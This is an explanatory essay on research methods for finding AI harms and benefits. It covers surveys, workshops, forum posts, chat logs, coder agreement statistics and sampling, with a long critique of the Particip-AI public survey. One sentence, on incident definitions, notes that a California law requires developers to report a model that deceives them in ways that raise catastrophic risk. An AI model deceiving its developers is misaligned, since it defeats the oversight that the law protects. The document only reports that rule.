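# Surveys, Workshops and Usage Data as Ways to Identify the Risks and Benefits of AI

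## Ways of finding out how AI helps and harms people

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and the public bodies that regulate it, need to know how it affects both its users and other people. Developers test a system before release, but these tests are designed to find failures that somebody has already thought of. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that attacks, unplanned uses and behaviour that did not appear in testing can reveal other failures once a system is in use. Tests also give an incomplete picture of benefits. A laboratory test can show that a chatbot translates well, but not whether anyone relies on it to read letters from a landlord.

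To learn how AI helps and harms people, researchers run surveys, interviews and workshops, read what people write about AI on public forums, and analyse records of conversations with AI systems where a company gives them access. Figures from two of these sources can seem to contradict each other even when both are correct, because they measure different things.

### Risk and harm

A risk is a harm that may happen. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers justify the claim that an advanced AI system is safe, uses safety engineers' more exact definition, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A harm is a setback that someone has suffered. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study of about 575,000 Reddit posts, includes setbacks to a person's interests, autonomy or lived experience. For example, once fraudsters can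 clone voices, a bank customer is at risk of fraud, and the harm occurs when a fraudster uses a cloned voice to empty the customer's account.

Official definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. According to a comparison by Sidhu and colleagues, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Union's AI Act use the terms "incident" and "serious incident" only for harm that has occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes events that nearly caused harm. California's law on the most advanced models goes further in one respect by requiring developers to report a model that deceives them in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. Anyone comparing the number of incidents in two collections first has to check what each counts as an incident.

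It also matters whether a person expects a harm or has experienced it. An anticipated harm may never happen, or may happen in a form nobody described. An experienced harm did happen, but the person may be wrong about its cause. For example, a job applicant may blame screening software that the employer does not use, or may never learn that such software rejected them. Rowe and colleagues treat fear as a harm in its own right where a post clearly expresses anxiety, dread or distress, so someone who writes that they expect to lose their job to AI may be reporting both an anticipated loss of income and distress they already feel. Benefits can also be either anticipated or experienced.

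### Asking people and observing them

Elicited data are answers that people give to researchers' questions. In a participatory method, researchers collect these data by asking people who use AI, or are affected by it, to name or judge its uses, benefits and harms.

Such methods draw on three older traditions. Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when researchers and trade unions worked together on the computer systems that employers were bringing into workplaces. Technology assessment developed around parliaments. The US Congress created an office for it in 1972, staffed by experts, and from the late 1980s the Danish Board of Technology invited lay citizens to question experts and write their own recommendations. Speculative design began in art and design schools and uses imagined products to prompt debate about which futures people want. *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues,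 2024) names speculative design as one of the sources of its survey, which asks members of the public to imagine uses of AI and their consequences. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) mentions earlier workshops on generative AI that borrowed from technology assessment.

Usage data come from text that people write without a researcher asking them to. This is true of both public posts and conversation logs, so the two are easy to confuse. Public posts are what people write about AI for others to read, on forums such as Reddit. Conversation logs record what users typed to an AI system and what it answered, and usually only the company that runs the system holds them.

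Estimates of how people use AI depend on whether researchers count forum posts or chatbot messages. An article in the Harvard Business Review named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, based on posts on Reddit, Quora and similar forums. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, instead classified a representative sample of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot. Less than 2% of the messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI*. People are more likely to post about an attachment to a chatbot than about having it reword an email. But a small share of messages can still involve many people, since about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025.

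Logs record the routine use that nobody posts about, but they cover only one product's users and only what happens in the conversation. A log may include the medical advice a user received but not what the user did next. Posts can fill some of these gaps. Rowe and colleagues list harms to third parties, worries about what companies do with data, and the precautions people take outside the product, none of which a company can find in its own records.

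### Five things to want from a method

A researcher may want *coverage*, which means finding as many as possible of the kinds of harm or benefit that matter. Another aim is to measure *prevalence*, or how common a given harm or benefit is in a stated population. Prevalence always needs a denominator, since 2% of messages is different from 2% of users. Researchers may also want *early warning*, which means noticing a new harm while there is still time to act, or an *explanation* of why something matters to people, which a count seldom reveals. Finally, the people affected may want *a say* in what happens, even where their answers teach the researchers nothing new.

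These aims conflict in practice. Twenty long interviews with people whose chatbot companion has disappeared may explain their grief well without showing how common it is. A representative poll that offers a fixed list of ten risks can measure concern about those ten but cannot identify others. Rowe and colleagues could see reactions on Reddit to a withdrawn chatbot model within days, but Reddit's users are younger, more often male, more American and more highly educated than the general public, so the number of posts is a poor guide to how common the reaction was. Logs can show precisely which tasks people use one product for, but they give those people no influence over the product. Consultation does not guarantee influence either, as critics of token participation insist.

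A study doesn't have to serve all five aims. One that tries to collect as many kinds of harm as possible can use an unrepresentative sample, but it is a mistake to quote its percentages as if they described the population.

### From free text to numbers

Interviews, open survey questions, posts and logs all produce text, which researchers have to code, or sort into named categories, before they can count anything in it. *(I Can't Get No) Saturation* (van Rijnsoever, 2017) describes a code as a label on a unique piece of information. The answer "AI could take my sister's job and read her email" would get two codes, one for job loss and one for privacy. Researchers can draw the codes from the text itself (open coding) or apply a list they already have (closed coding). Many now do the open coding by hand on part of the material and use a language model for the closed coding, as Mun and colleagues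 did with GPT-4.

A codebook's rules for doubtful cases affect a study's totals. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares AI incidents with what companies disclose. Its coders must mark an AI harm as hypothetical if a firm reports past cyberattacks and adds that AI may worsen future ones, even though the past attacks were real. They count job cuts as a harm where AI takes over the work of the people dismissed, but do not count slower hiring. A research team that counted slower hiring would report more harm from the same documents.

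Two people who apply the same codebook will sometimes disagree. The simplest check is the share of items on which they agree, but some of that agreement would arise even if both were guessing. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes it:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the coders' actual agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders each read 100 answers and decide whether each one mentions job loss. The table gives two invented cases.

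| | Common concern | Rare concern |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders apply the code | 40 | 5 |
| Only coder A applies it | 5 | 5 |
| Only coder B applies it | 10 | 10 |
| Neither applies it | 45 | 80 |
| Observed agreement (Po) | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement (Pe) | 50% | 78% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 |

For the common concern, coder A applies the code to 45 answers and coder B to 50. By chance, both would say yes in 0.45 × 0.50 of cases and both would say no in 0.55 × 0.50, for a total chance agreement of 0.50. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. For the rare concern, both coders say no most of the time, so they would agree 78% of the time by chance, and the same 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.32.

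Kappa can be low even when coders agree on most items if a category is rare or nearly universal, as many are in research on AI harms. When two of Rowe and colleagues' researchers judged whether a language model had summarised posts correctly, they agreed on 92% of the summaries, but kappa was 0.29. Almost every summary was correct, so the agreement expected by chance was close to 89%. On a widely used scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. McHugh, writing for medical researchers, considers anything below 0.60 inadequate, but also doubts that trained coders guess in the way the formula assumes. McHugh suggests reporting kappa and plain agreement together, which seems sensible. Neither figure shows that the coders are right, since both coders can misread a text in the same way.

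Two further measures, precision and recall, apply when a program picks out the relevant texts. Precision is the share of the picked texts that are relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant texts that the program picked. Rowe and colleagues had a language model search about 5.7 million posts for accounts of AI harm, then checked 50 posts it had picked and 50 it had rejected. They report a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97, which corresponds to 35 relevant posts among the 50 picked and one among the 50 rejected.

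The recall figure overstates how well the search found relevant posts, because the check used equal numbers of picked and rejected posts. In the full collection, the model rejected about nine posts for every one it picked. If one in fifty of those rejected posts was relevant, as in the check, the model missed roughly 100,000 relevant posts and found about 400,000, which would make recall about 0.80. This estimate rests on a single missed post, so the true recall could be well above or below that. The team reasonably preferred false alarms to missed harms for early warning, but both kinds of error matter when estimating how common the harms are.

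### The chance that somebody mentions a concern

How many people must researchers ask before they can expect to hear of a rare concern? Let p be the probability that any one person mentions it. The probability that this person does not is 1 − p. If n people answer independently, so that no one's answer affects anyone else's, the probability that all of them leave it out is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one mention is what remains:

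1 − (1 − p)^n

Mun and colleagues had 295 participants, so a concern that each had a 1% chance of mentioning had about a 95% chance of coming up at least once. If each had a 0.1% chance of mentioning it, that drops to about 26%. With 45 participants, even the 1% concern has only about a 36% chance of coming up. Common themes require far fewer people. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* (Weller, Vickers and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a theme with a prevalence of 20%, which has a 95% chance of appearing in 14 interviews. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires about 3/p people, where p is the probability that each person mentions the concern, so a concern at 0.1% requires about 3,000.

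The result applies to each concern separately. If twenty different concerns are each held by 1% of people, a survey of 295 people will miss one of them on average, and the responses won't show which.

p can also differ from the share of people who have suffered the harm. A person counts towards p only if they have the concern, think of it at that moment and are willing to write it down, and a coder then recognises it. If 4% of people have met a harm and a quarter of those would bring it up, p is 1%. Coverage therefore depends on the wording of the question and the respondent's patience as well as on sample size. Weller and colleagues tested this on 28 sets of interviews in which people listed everything they could think of on a topic, such as fruits or scary things. Ten full lists captured 95% of the most salient ideas. When the researchers counted only three answers per person, ten people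 yielded 53%. New ideas also stopped appearing sooner when answers were short, so a researcher who stops when nothing new appears may miss ideas that respondents lacked the patience to list.

Researchers can raise p by choosing whom to ask. Suppose only delivery drivers experience a certain harm, a quarter of them would mention it, and they make up 1% of the population. A random sample of 295 people would have about a 52% chance of including someone who mentions the harm, while a sample of 12 drivers would have a 97% chance. In van Rijnsoever's simulations, when codes were rare, random sampling could need more than a thousand sources to find them all, while a search that added something new at every step needed about 46. Such a search requires knowing roughly where to look, and it can't show how common a harm is.

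Workshop participants hear one another, so their contributions aren't independent. Govers and colleagues describe several ways this can suppress ideas. People wait for their turn to speak, they hold back for fear of judgement, and a group can become fixated on its early suggestions. Some procedures also screen out ideas. In a Futures Wheel, a group maps the consequences of a change, and then the consequences of those, in rings. Participants enter a first-order consequence only if everyone finds it plausible, so one sceptic can exclude a correct warning.

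Govers and colleagues brought 54 people together in ten workshops to test AI assistance with such exercises. If those people had answered separately, and each had a 1% chance of mentioning a particular concern, there would have been about a 42% chance that at least one would mention it. If each group behaved like a single respondent with the same 1% chance, that figure would be about 10%. But one person's remark can also remind another of something that neither would have written on a form, so a group may do better than the same people apart. The formula doesn't show which effect is stronger, so researchers would have to compare groups with people working alone.

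## Particip-AI: asking the public to imagine uses, benefits and harms

Particip-AI is a survey about uses of AI that may not exist yet. Mun and colleagues, a team from Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, published it in October 2024. They argued that general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT had made AI easier for the public to use, but that a small number of people still controlled its development. The survey asks members of the public what they would use AI for, what good and harm one of those uses might do, and whether anyone should develop it.

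### From an idea to a verdict

The survey introduces an invented technology, Tech-X, and a future version of it, Tech-X 10. Participants brainstorm uses for the technology and choose one. They describe the benefits of that use, the harms that could follow from misuse, and the harms that could follow from failure. They then describe the harms and benefits of not developing it. Finally, they decide whether developers should build it. Participants also rate the impacts they describe, so the researchers can compare these ratings with the final decision.

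The table follows an invented participant whose father has just left hospital with several pages of instructions about his medicines.

| Step | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Chosen use | A tool that explains hospital papers in plain language |
| Benefit of developing it | My father takes the right pills at the right time |
| Harm from misuse | Somebody uses his medical details to sell him a fake cure |
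| Harm from failure | The tool gets a dose wrong and he falls ill |
| Harm of not developing it | He goes on misreading his instructions |
| Benefit of not developing it | He keeps asking the pharmacist, who notices other problems |
| Verdict | Develop it |

An invented technology keeps people's opinions of a particular company out of their answers. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, made up a chatbot called Waso because a known product such as ChatGPT could have biased the responses. But participants then have to fill in the details themselves. One person may picture Tech-X 10 as a chatbot with a better memory and another as a machine that runs a hospital ward, so they may disagree about its dangers only because they have different machines in mind.

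Asking separately about misuse and failure helps participants think of more than one way for things to go wrong. If the survey had asked only what could go wrong, the participant in the table might have described the wrong dose and never mentioned fraud. The failure question also helps with a problem that Li and colleagues see in much research on public attitudes, which concentrates on AI's effects on society and assumes that the technology works.

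Neither question covers harms from a tool that works as intended and nobody misuses. Suppose the tool explains medicines so well that the hospital dismisses the nurse who used to do it. The participant might mention the nurse keeping the job as a benefit of not developing the tool, but no question asks about this directly. The grief that Rowe and colleagues found on Reddit after a company withdrew a chatbot model would be just as hard to place, because the model hadn't broken down and its users hadn't misused it. Another question, about harms from normal use or from the end of a service, would lengthen the survey but give participants an obvious place to raise such concerns.

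### The option of not developing a use

Participants answer the questions about non-development by describing a counterfactual, which is what would happen if people acted differently. Any claim that a technology does good or harm depends on a counterfactual, because the technology's effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. For example, a tool that makes mistakes can still be an improvement if people make more mistakes without it.

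*When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) applies this idea to organisations deciding whether to use an AI system. It calls a poor decision caused by the AI a counterfactual miss, and a good decision caused by the AI a counterfactual hit. In the case of the hospital tool, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients make a mistake with their medicines when they read the papers alone, and that 60 do so with the tool. If 45 of those 60 would have made a mistake anyway and the tool misled the other 15, then the net reduction of 40 mistakes combines 55 that the tool prevented and 15 that it caused.

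On a simple count of mistakes, the hospital should adopt the tool. But if it considers a mistake caused by the tool four times as bad as one the patient would have made anyway, the 15 new mistakes count as 60 and outweigh the 55 prevented ones. Lehner and Yeo argue that counterfactual misses may weigh disproportionately on people deciding whether to deploy a tool, and that hindsight bias makes these misses seem more frequent than they are. Prevented mistakes are also harder to see, because a patient who took the wrong dose on the tool's advice can complain, but nobody can identify the 55 patients who would have taken the wrong dose without it.

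A survey that asks only about the harms of AI leaves out what happens if a use is not developed. Particip-AI asks participants to consider who would then go without help, and also what society might gain. Mun and colleagues report that the answers revealed concerns about techno-solutionism, the tendency to treat a social problem as one that technology can solve. For example, the participant in the table might decide that the hospital should write clearer instructions instead.

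Few other studies have offered the public this choice. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) reviewed related studies in *Why (Not) Use AI?* and knew of none besides Particip-AI that had examined lay people's decisions about developing an AI use when they could also choose not to develop it. Mun led both projects, so the claim is partly about the lead author's own earlier work.

"Not developing" can mean different things to different participants, however. One may assume that life goes on as before, another that people will find a different solution, and a third that a company abroad will build the tool anyway, so refusing it at home achieves little. People with the same values could therefore reach different verdicts. Researchers could reduce the ambiguity by stating the alternative, for instance that patients would continue to rely on the pharmacist, but participants would then be judging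 the researchers' idea of the future instead of their own.

### Who took part and who sorted the answers

Mun and colleagues recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research, and obtained 295 responses. Participants took a median of 25.2 minutes to come up with uses, think through five kinds of consequence and answer questions about themselves, so most had only a few minutes for each step. They may have been able to think of more misuses than they wrote down, as in the interviews that Weller and colleagues studied.

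The team divided recruitment into ten groups, averaging 30 people each, by combining two age bands with five ethnic categories: White, Mixed, Asian, Black and Other. If the groups were equal in size, each ethnic category would make up a fifth of the sample, far more than the smaller categories' shares of the US population.

Recruiting more people from small groups makes their concerns more likely to come up. If 5% of the people in one ethnic category would mention a concern, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 60 participants from that category will mention it. In a sample that matched the population, a category that made up 5% of the population would supply only about 15 people, and the chance would fall to 54%.

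The same choice distorts percentages for the whole sample. Suppose 30% of that group and 10% of everyone else mention a harm. In a sample where the group makes up a fifth, 14% of participants mention the harm, but in a population where it makes up a twentieth, only 11% would. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each group's answers by its share of the population. Weighting can't make up for the absence of people who never join a survey platform, who are probably less comfortable with computers on average than those who do. Some answers may also not be the participant's own, since 6% of the Prolific respondents in *Hybrid Panels* (2026) said they used AI to write responses or choose options.

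People coded about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4 coded the rest. Kappa, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.51 (inadequate by McHugh's standard) to 0.87 (almost perfect on Landis and Koch's scale) across different parts of the coding.

Suppose two coders each place 10% of the answers in the same category. At a kappa of 0.87, the top of that range, the second coder would agree with about 88% of the first coder's choices for that category. At 0.51, the bottom, this drops to about 56%, so the coders could report the same total while disagreeing about nearly half of the answers in it. A finding about a large category would probably still hold, but a quotation or an average rating from a small category with poor agreement needs checking against the original answers.

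### The uses and harms that people named

Participants thought of many more uses in their personal lives than at work. Mun and colleagues contrast this, and the interest in uses for society, with the business focus of most AI development. The answers suggest that a developer who considered only what employers will pay for would overlook things people want help with. The answers are weaker evidence of demand, because suggesting an idea takes little effort. Someone who imagines a meal planner might never use one, but might use a dull invoicing tool every day.

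Uses that serve society as a whole rose from 0.3% for Tech-X to 8.7% for Tech-X 10. One explanation is that people expect present-day AI to help individuals and more advanced AI to help with public problems such as disease. The order of the questions may also have contributed, since participants who had already given their personal ideas for Tech-X had to think of other kinds of uses for Tech-X 10. A survey that asked half the participants only about Tech-X 10 could separate the two explanations.

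The most common harms from misuse differed from the most common harms from failure. This is one of the better-supported results because the same people answered both questions about the same use, so the difference can't come from one group having chosen more dangerous uses or being more anxious about AI. The result supports asking about misuse and failure separately, since a survey that asks about only one will give a partial list of harms.

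Participants imagined harms that included distrust in AI and in institutions, which can arise without anyone losing money or being injured. In the hospital example, the father might stop believing what any doctor tells him after one bad explanation from the tool. Mun and colleagues present such answers as a complement to the harms that experts define.

Their severity ratings need to be read more cautiously. Among the harms from misuse, "reducing progress" had the highest average rating, at 7.50, but only about six people named it. If one of those six had rated it six points lower, the average would have dropped to 6.50.

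Rankings of averages tend to put small groups at the top and bottom even when there is no real difference. Suppose twenty kinds of harm all have a true average rating of 6, and individual ratings typically differ from this by 2 points. Ten of the harms have six raters each, and the other ten have sixty each. By chance alone, the highest average would be about 7.3 among the small groups and about 6.4 among the large ones. The harms in first and last place would nearly always be ones that few people had rated.

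Coding errors add to the problem. If a coder wrongly put 1% of the other 289 participants' answers in this category, it would contain about three misplaced answers and six correct ones, so about a third of the ratings in its average would be about other harms.

The six answers are still evidence that some people have this concern. But participants rated only the harms they thought of themselves, and they may take those harms more seriously than others would. To find out how serious the public considers this concern, researchers would need a second survey in which everyone rates the same list of harms.

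### What went with a vote to develop

At the end of the survey, 83% of participants said that developers should build the use they had chosen. A random sample of 295 people would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, but the way participants chose their uses matters more. They had thought of several possibilities and then picked one, and most people probably pick something they would like to have. The 83% figure therefore measures support for the ideas people chose to write about, not public support for AI development or support for a given use among people who hadn't proposed it. When Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues presented ten ready-made uses instead, support varied greatly between them.

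Mun and colleagues used regression to see which considerations were associated with a favourable verdict. Regression estimates how strongly each factor is related to an outcome when the other factors are held constant. A positive coefficient means that people who gave a factor more weight were more inclined to favour development, and a negative one means that they were less inclined to.

The coefficients have standard errors of about 0.07, which is how far each estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. The table's 95% confidence intervals are approximate and extend two standard errors on either side of each estimate.

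| Factor | Coefficient | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harms of not developing the use | 0.27 | 0.13 to 0.41 |
| Benefits of not developing it | −0.20 | −0.34 to −0.06 |
| Benefits of developing it | 0.16 | 0.02 to 0.30 |

All three estimates have the sign one would expect if people weighed one future against the other. People favoured a use more when they saw more harm in going without it, and less when they saw more to gain from going without it. None of the three intervals includes zero. The data therefore support Mun and colleagues' statement that the perceived impact of not developing a use predicts people's verdict on it.

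It is tempting to go further and say that the harms of not developing a use matter most to people, because 0.27 is the largest figure. The estimates aren't precise enough for that. The gap between 0.27 and 0.16 is 0.11. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.07² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.10

so the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors wide, and a difference of that size often appears by chance. On the same assumption, the figures would fit quite well with all three factors having equal weight. A survey would need about 950 participants, more than three times as many, before a gap of 0.11 reached two standard errors.

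The errors are probably related, because two of the factors overlap. In the hospital example, the benefit of developing the tool is that the father takes the right pills, and the harm of not developing it is that he goes on taking the wrong ones, which is the same consequence described twice. When two factors overlap like this, a regression can't easily separate their effects. If it overestimates one, it tends to underestimate the other, which makes the difference between them even less certain. The benefit of not developing the tool is more distinct, since the father's talks with the pharmacist appear nowhere else in the participant's answers.

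With 83% in favour, only about 50 people voted against their chosen use, so the regression's comparison of supporters and opponents depends heavily on that small group.

The data are also correlational, so they can't show that thinking about non-development changed anybody's mind. Some participants may have rated the harm of going without the tool as serious because they liked it from the start. General enthusiasm for technology could also raise both the harm rating and support for developing the tool. Researchers could test whether the questions themselves influence verdicts by randomly selecting half the participants to skip the non-development questions, then comparing the two groups. If the groups voted alike, there would be little reason to think that the questions change decisions, though they would still be worth asking for the harms they reveal.

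### Uses that only one person judged

Each participant judged a single use that they had picked themselves. This makes the answers concrete, and people may know a lot about a problem they want solved. But it also means that the researchers can't separate the effect of the use from the effect of the person. If older participants were more worried about misuse, for example, the reason could be that they are more cautious by temperament, or that they chose medical uses where misuse is more dangerous.

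The design can't measure disagreement about a specific use either. The son or daughter in the table supports the hospital tool, but the father may not want a machine to read his papers, and the pharmacist may know of risks that neither has considered. Participants can mention other people in their answers, but those people don't judge the use themselves. To decide about a particular product, a developer would have to ask everyone it affects about the same proposal. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues came closer to this by presenting new participants with uses drawn from what people had described in earlier studies, including Particip-AI.

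Mun and colleagues describe their study as medium-scale and a first step. Because all participants lived in the United States, the results provide little evidence about countries where people have different experiences of public services, employers or the state. An American who worries about the cost of a doctor may value medical advice from AI more than someone with free health care. Researchers can use the questions elsewhere with little change, but they would need to compile the list of harms and run the regressions again.

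### Limits of unaided imagination

Participants can name only the harms they think of, and these may be of a few familiar kinds. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, tested whether reading stories would widen the range. They collected 38 ideas for consumer health products, such as an app that estimates heart rate through a phone camera, and used a language model to turn them into short stories about people who use the products. Among participants who hadn't read the stories, 79.1% of answers were about privacy or well-being. Participants who had read them spread their answers more evenly over all 17 kinds of harm in the study.

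This suggests that a survey without such help may underestimate the range of harms that people would recognise as important. But the stories may have supplied some of the answers, because the researchers had the model specify a potential harm and a way the product might fail before it wrote each story. A reader who then mentions unequal treatment may have understood a new risk, or may be repeating what happened to the character. In Particip-AI, showing the stories produces a wider list of harms than asking participants unaided, but that list partly reflects what the language model wrote. Researchers could collect the unaided answers before showing the stories, and report the two lists separately.

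People may also miss a harm because it arises far from where they use the system. Li and colleagues gave 960 US adults realistic scenarios in which a generative AI system went wrong. Participants were widely aware of failures that appear in the output, such as hallucinations (invented information presented as fact), but often unaware of failures caused by a developer's choices, such as how a company collects and uses data. Someone who imagines a tool for hospital papers can easily picture a wrong dose, but is less likely to ask whose medical records the company used to build it.

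This gives some support to Mun and colleagues' view that the lists of lay people and experts complement each other. Experts can add harms that users never see, while users can describe consequences in their own lives that an expert might not think of. But when a harm is missing from the answers, a public survey alone can't show whether people consider it unimportant or have never heard of it. A follow-up question about a few less visible harms would help, as long as the researchers kept the prompted answers separate from the spontaneous ones.

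### Forecasts that nobody has checked

Particip-AI collects only the benefits and harms that participants anticipate. The survey has no way to check whether any of them later occurred, so it can't show whether participants are good at foreseeing the effects of AI.

Researchers could check some of the answers by fixing the list of harms, waiting several years, and looking for each one in incident records and users' accounts. They would have to count the events that the list missed as well as those it predicted, because a long enough list will include almost anything. They would also need a comparison, such as a list that experts made at the same time. Some forecasts would still be impossible to score. If people warn that a use is dangerous and developers don't develop it, the harm never occurs, though the warning may have been right. Forecasts about not developing a use can't be checked if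 developers do build the tool, since nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

In an October 2026 paper, Rowe and colleagues object that participatory methods in general are resource-intensive, narrow in scope and slow compared with how quickly companies deploy AI. They cite Particip-AI among the participatory approaches to AI policy. They analyzed Reddit posts instead, so they didn't need to design a survey or recruit participants.

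High cost is a weaker objection to an online survey than to workshops or long interviews. If the mean completion time was close to the median, the 295 responses took participants roughly 124 hours in total. At the $12 an hour that Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues paid in their later survey, that comes to about $1,500, excluding the platform's fees and the researchers' own work. GPT-4 also did most of the coding. Another team could repeat the survey each year at modest expense, using the same questions to track how people's expectations change.

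The objection about scope is stronger, because a few hundred people who each judge one use can't keep up with all the ways people now use AI. But with Particip-AI, researchers can ask about a use before anyone has built it, while an analysis of posts has to wait until people have something to write about. They can also ask every participant about benefits and about the consequences of going without a technology, which few people would discuss unprompted on a forum. Rowe and colleagues want posts to show where slower, more detailed research of this kind is most needed, not to replace it.

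## How the form of the question changes the answers

Participants in Particip-AI had to think up a use of AI and the harms it might do. Researchers can instead give people a use to judge, ask them to write a story, offer them a list of harms, or have an interviewer follow up on whatever they mention. The choice affects which hopes and worries people raise, and therefore the percentages researchers publish. In late 2025, 64% of Americans said they were worried about job loss when a pollster included it on a list. In the same weeks, about 25% of North American users of the chatbot Claude raised jobs or the economy in an open interview.

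| Way of asking | What the researchers supplied | What people supplied | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given uses | Ten descriptions of AI uses | A verdict, a reason, and a condition for changing the verdict | 197 people on a survey platform |
| Written stories | A topic, a type of main character, and the instruction to show a harm | A plot of about 300 words | 156 residents of the European Union |
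| Fixed lists | 17 hopes and 20 harms | Choices and ratings | 51,993 Americans |
| Open interviews | A few core questions, with follow-ups by an AI | Answers in their own words | 80,508 Claude users |

### Verdicts on uses that somebody else chose

Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues wrote short descriptions of ten uses of AI. Five put AI in a job that people do now, such as telemarketer or lawyer. The other five were personal health tools, ranging from one that suggests tasty substitutes for unhealthy food to one that gives medical advice before a consultation. Each participant judged the five uses of one type, in random order.

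The researchers scored a vote for development as 1 and a vote against as −1, so an average score of m means that a share of (1 + m) / 2 was in favour. The health tools averaged 0.68, or 84% in favour, and the jobs averaged 0.18, or 59%. Support for individual uses varied much more.

| Use | Average score | Share in favour of development |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition planner | 0.86 | 93% |
| IT support specialist | 0.66 | 83% |
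| Medical advice | 0.34 | 67% |
| Telemarketer | 0.26 | 63% |
| Lawyer | 0.04 | 52% |
| Elementary school teacher | −0.24 | 38% |

About 100 people judged each use, so a share near 50% has a margin of error of roughly ten points. The order of the lawyer and the telemarketer could easily reverse in another sample, but the gap between the IT specialist and the teacher is too large for chance to explain.

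In Particip-AI, 83% of participants supported the use they had picked themselves. The health tools received as much support from people who hadn't picked them. This suggests that the high figure in Particip-AI may be due less to people's fondness for their own ideas than to the type of use they propose when they can choose freely, which is mostly personal. The comparison is loose, because the participants and the uses differed. But few people would have proposed a machine that teaches young children, so a survey that let participants choose the use would have recorded little of the opposition to it.

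Everyone in a group judged the same five uses, so the team could also compare participants, which Particip-AI could not do reliably. With other characteristics held constant, participants who weren't men scored development 0.29 lower than men did, or about 15 percentage points. Each step up in how often people used generative AI was associated with a score 0.14 to 0.15 higher, or about seven points. A study that recruits only AI users will therefore probably get more favourable answers, whatever the questions are.

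Participants explained their verdicts by completing a sentence that began "[the use] should be developed because" or "[the use] should not be developed because". The researchers had a language model, OpenAI's o1-mini, sort the explanations into cost-benefit reasoning, which looks at outcomes, and rule-based reasoning, which treats an action as right or wrong in itself. They compared its labels with those of three people on 100 answers, using a measure of agreement that is more reliable than kappa when some categories are rare. Agreement was almost perfect for both types of reasoning.

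More than 90% of the explanations for the nutrition planner and the IT specialist weighed costs and benefits. Rule-based reasoning was most common for the teacher (30%) and the lawyer (22%). For example, one participant objected to a use because "human interaction is better". If someone opposes an AI teacher for that reason, evidence that its pupils learn more may not change their mind.

The wording probably made people look more flexible than they are, however. Participants also had to complete the sentence "should not be developed if", or "should be developed if" when they had voted against. Someone who believes that no machine should ever teach a child has nothing to write there. Only about 2% of answers said that nothing would change the verdict. (The paper prints 0.02%, which would be less than one of the 985 answers.)

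The same question also revealed worries that a yes-or-no question would have hidden, because it required supporters to name a condition that would turn them against a use. When the use was a job, half of the conditions concerned effects on society. One supporter of the AI lawyer would oppose it if "it puts too many human lawyers out of work".

### Stories about how things go wrong

People who write a story about a harm have to explain how it comes about. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) used stories in this way to study generative AI in the news. In August and September 2023, they recruited 52 news consumers, 52 content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and 52 technology developers, all living in the European Union. Each participant wrote a story of about 300 words, set five years ahead, in which generative AI causes a risk or harm.

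Worse journalism appeared in nearly every story, and job loss and misinformation were common in all three groups. The stories also linked these harms. In a typical one, a newspaper under financial pressure publishes AI-written articles without checking them. Errors spread, and readers stop trusting the news or turn against one another. Someone who ticked "misinformation" on a list might have the same events in mind, but the researchers wouldn't learn that the person blames the newspaper's finances.

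The groups differed in their other concerns. Harm to people's well-being was prominent in the consumers' stories but marginal in the others, and mainly developers wrote about hackers. Part of this difference comes from the instructions, which required each writer to choose a main character from their own group. A consumer writing about a consumer will naturally describe what happens to readers. The team had introduced this requirement after people in a trial found it hard to imagine characters unlike themselves.

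Other parts of the task affected the stories. Before writing, participants read about generative AI's problems with accuracy, attribution and bias, and all three appear among the harms in the stories. The researchers promised a bonus for the top 10% of stories, judged partly on creativity, which may have rewarded drama. They also asked only for bad outcomes. The share of stories that mention a particular harm is therefore a poor estimate of how many people expect that harm.

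Writing a story also demands a lot of participants. Kieslich and colleagues analysed only 119 of the 156 stories. They removed 20 for being off topic, including 12 by news consumers, the group with no professional link to the subject. This excluded almost a quarter of the consumers, compared with 8% of each of the other groups. Of the writers who remained, 71% had a university degree.

The other 17 stories showed at least two of four signs that a language model had written them: a high score from detection software, less than 20 minutes spent writing, less than two minutes spent on the instructions, and the researchers' own suspicion. An honest participant who skimmed the instructions and wrote fast would have produced two of these signs.

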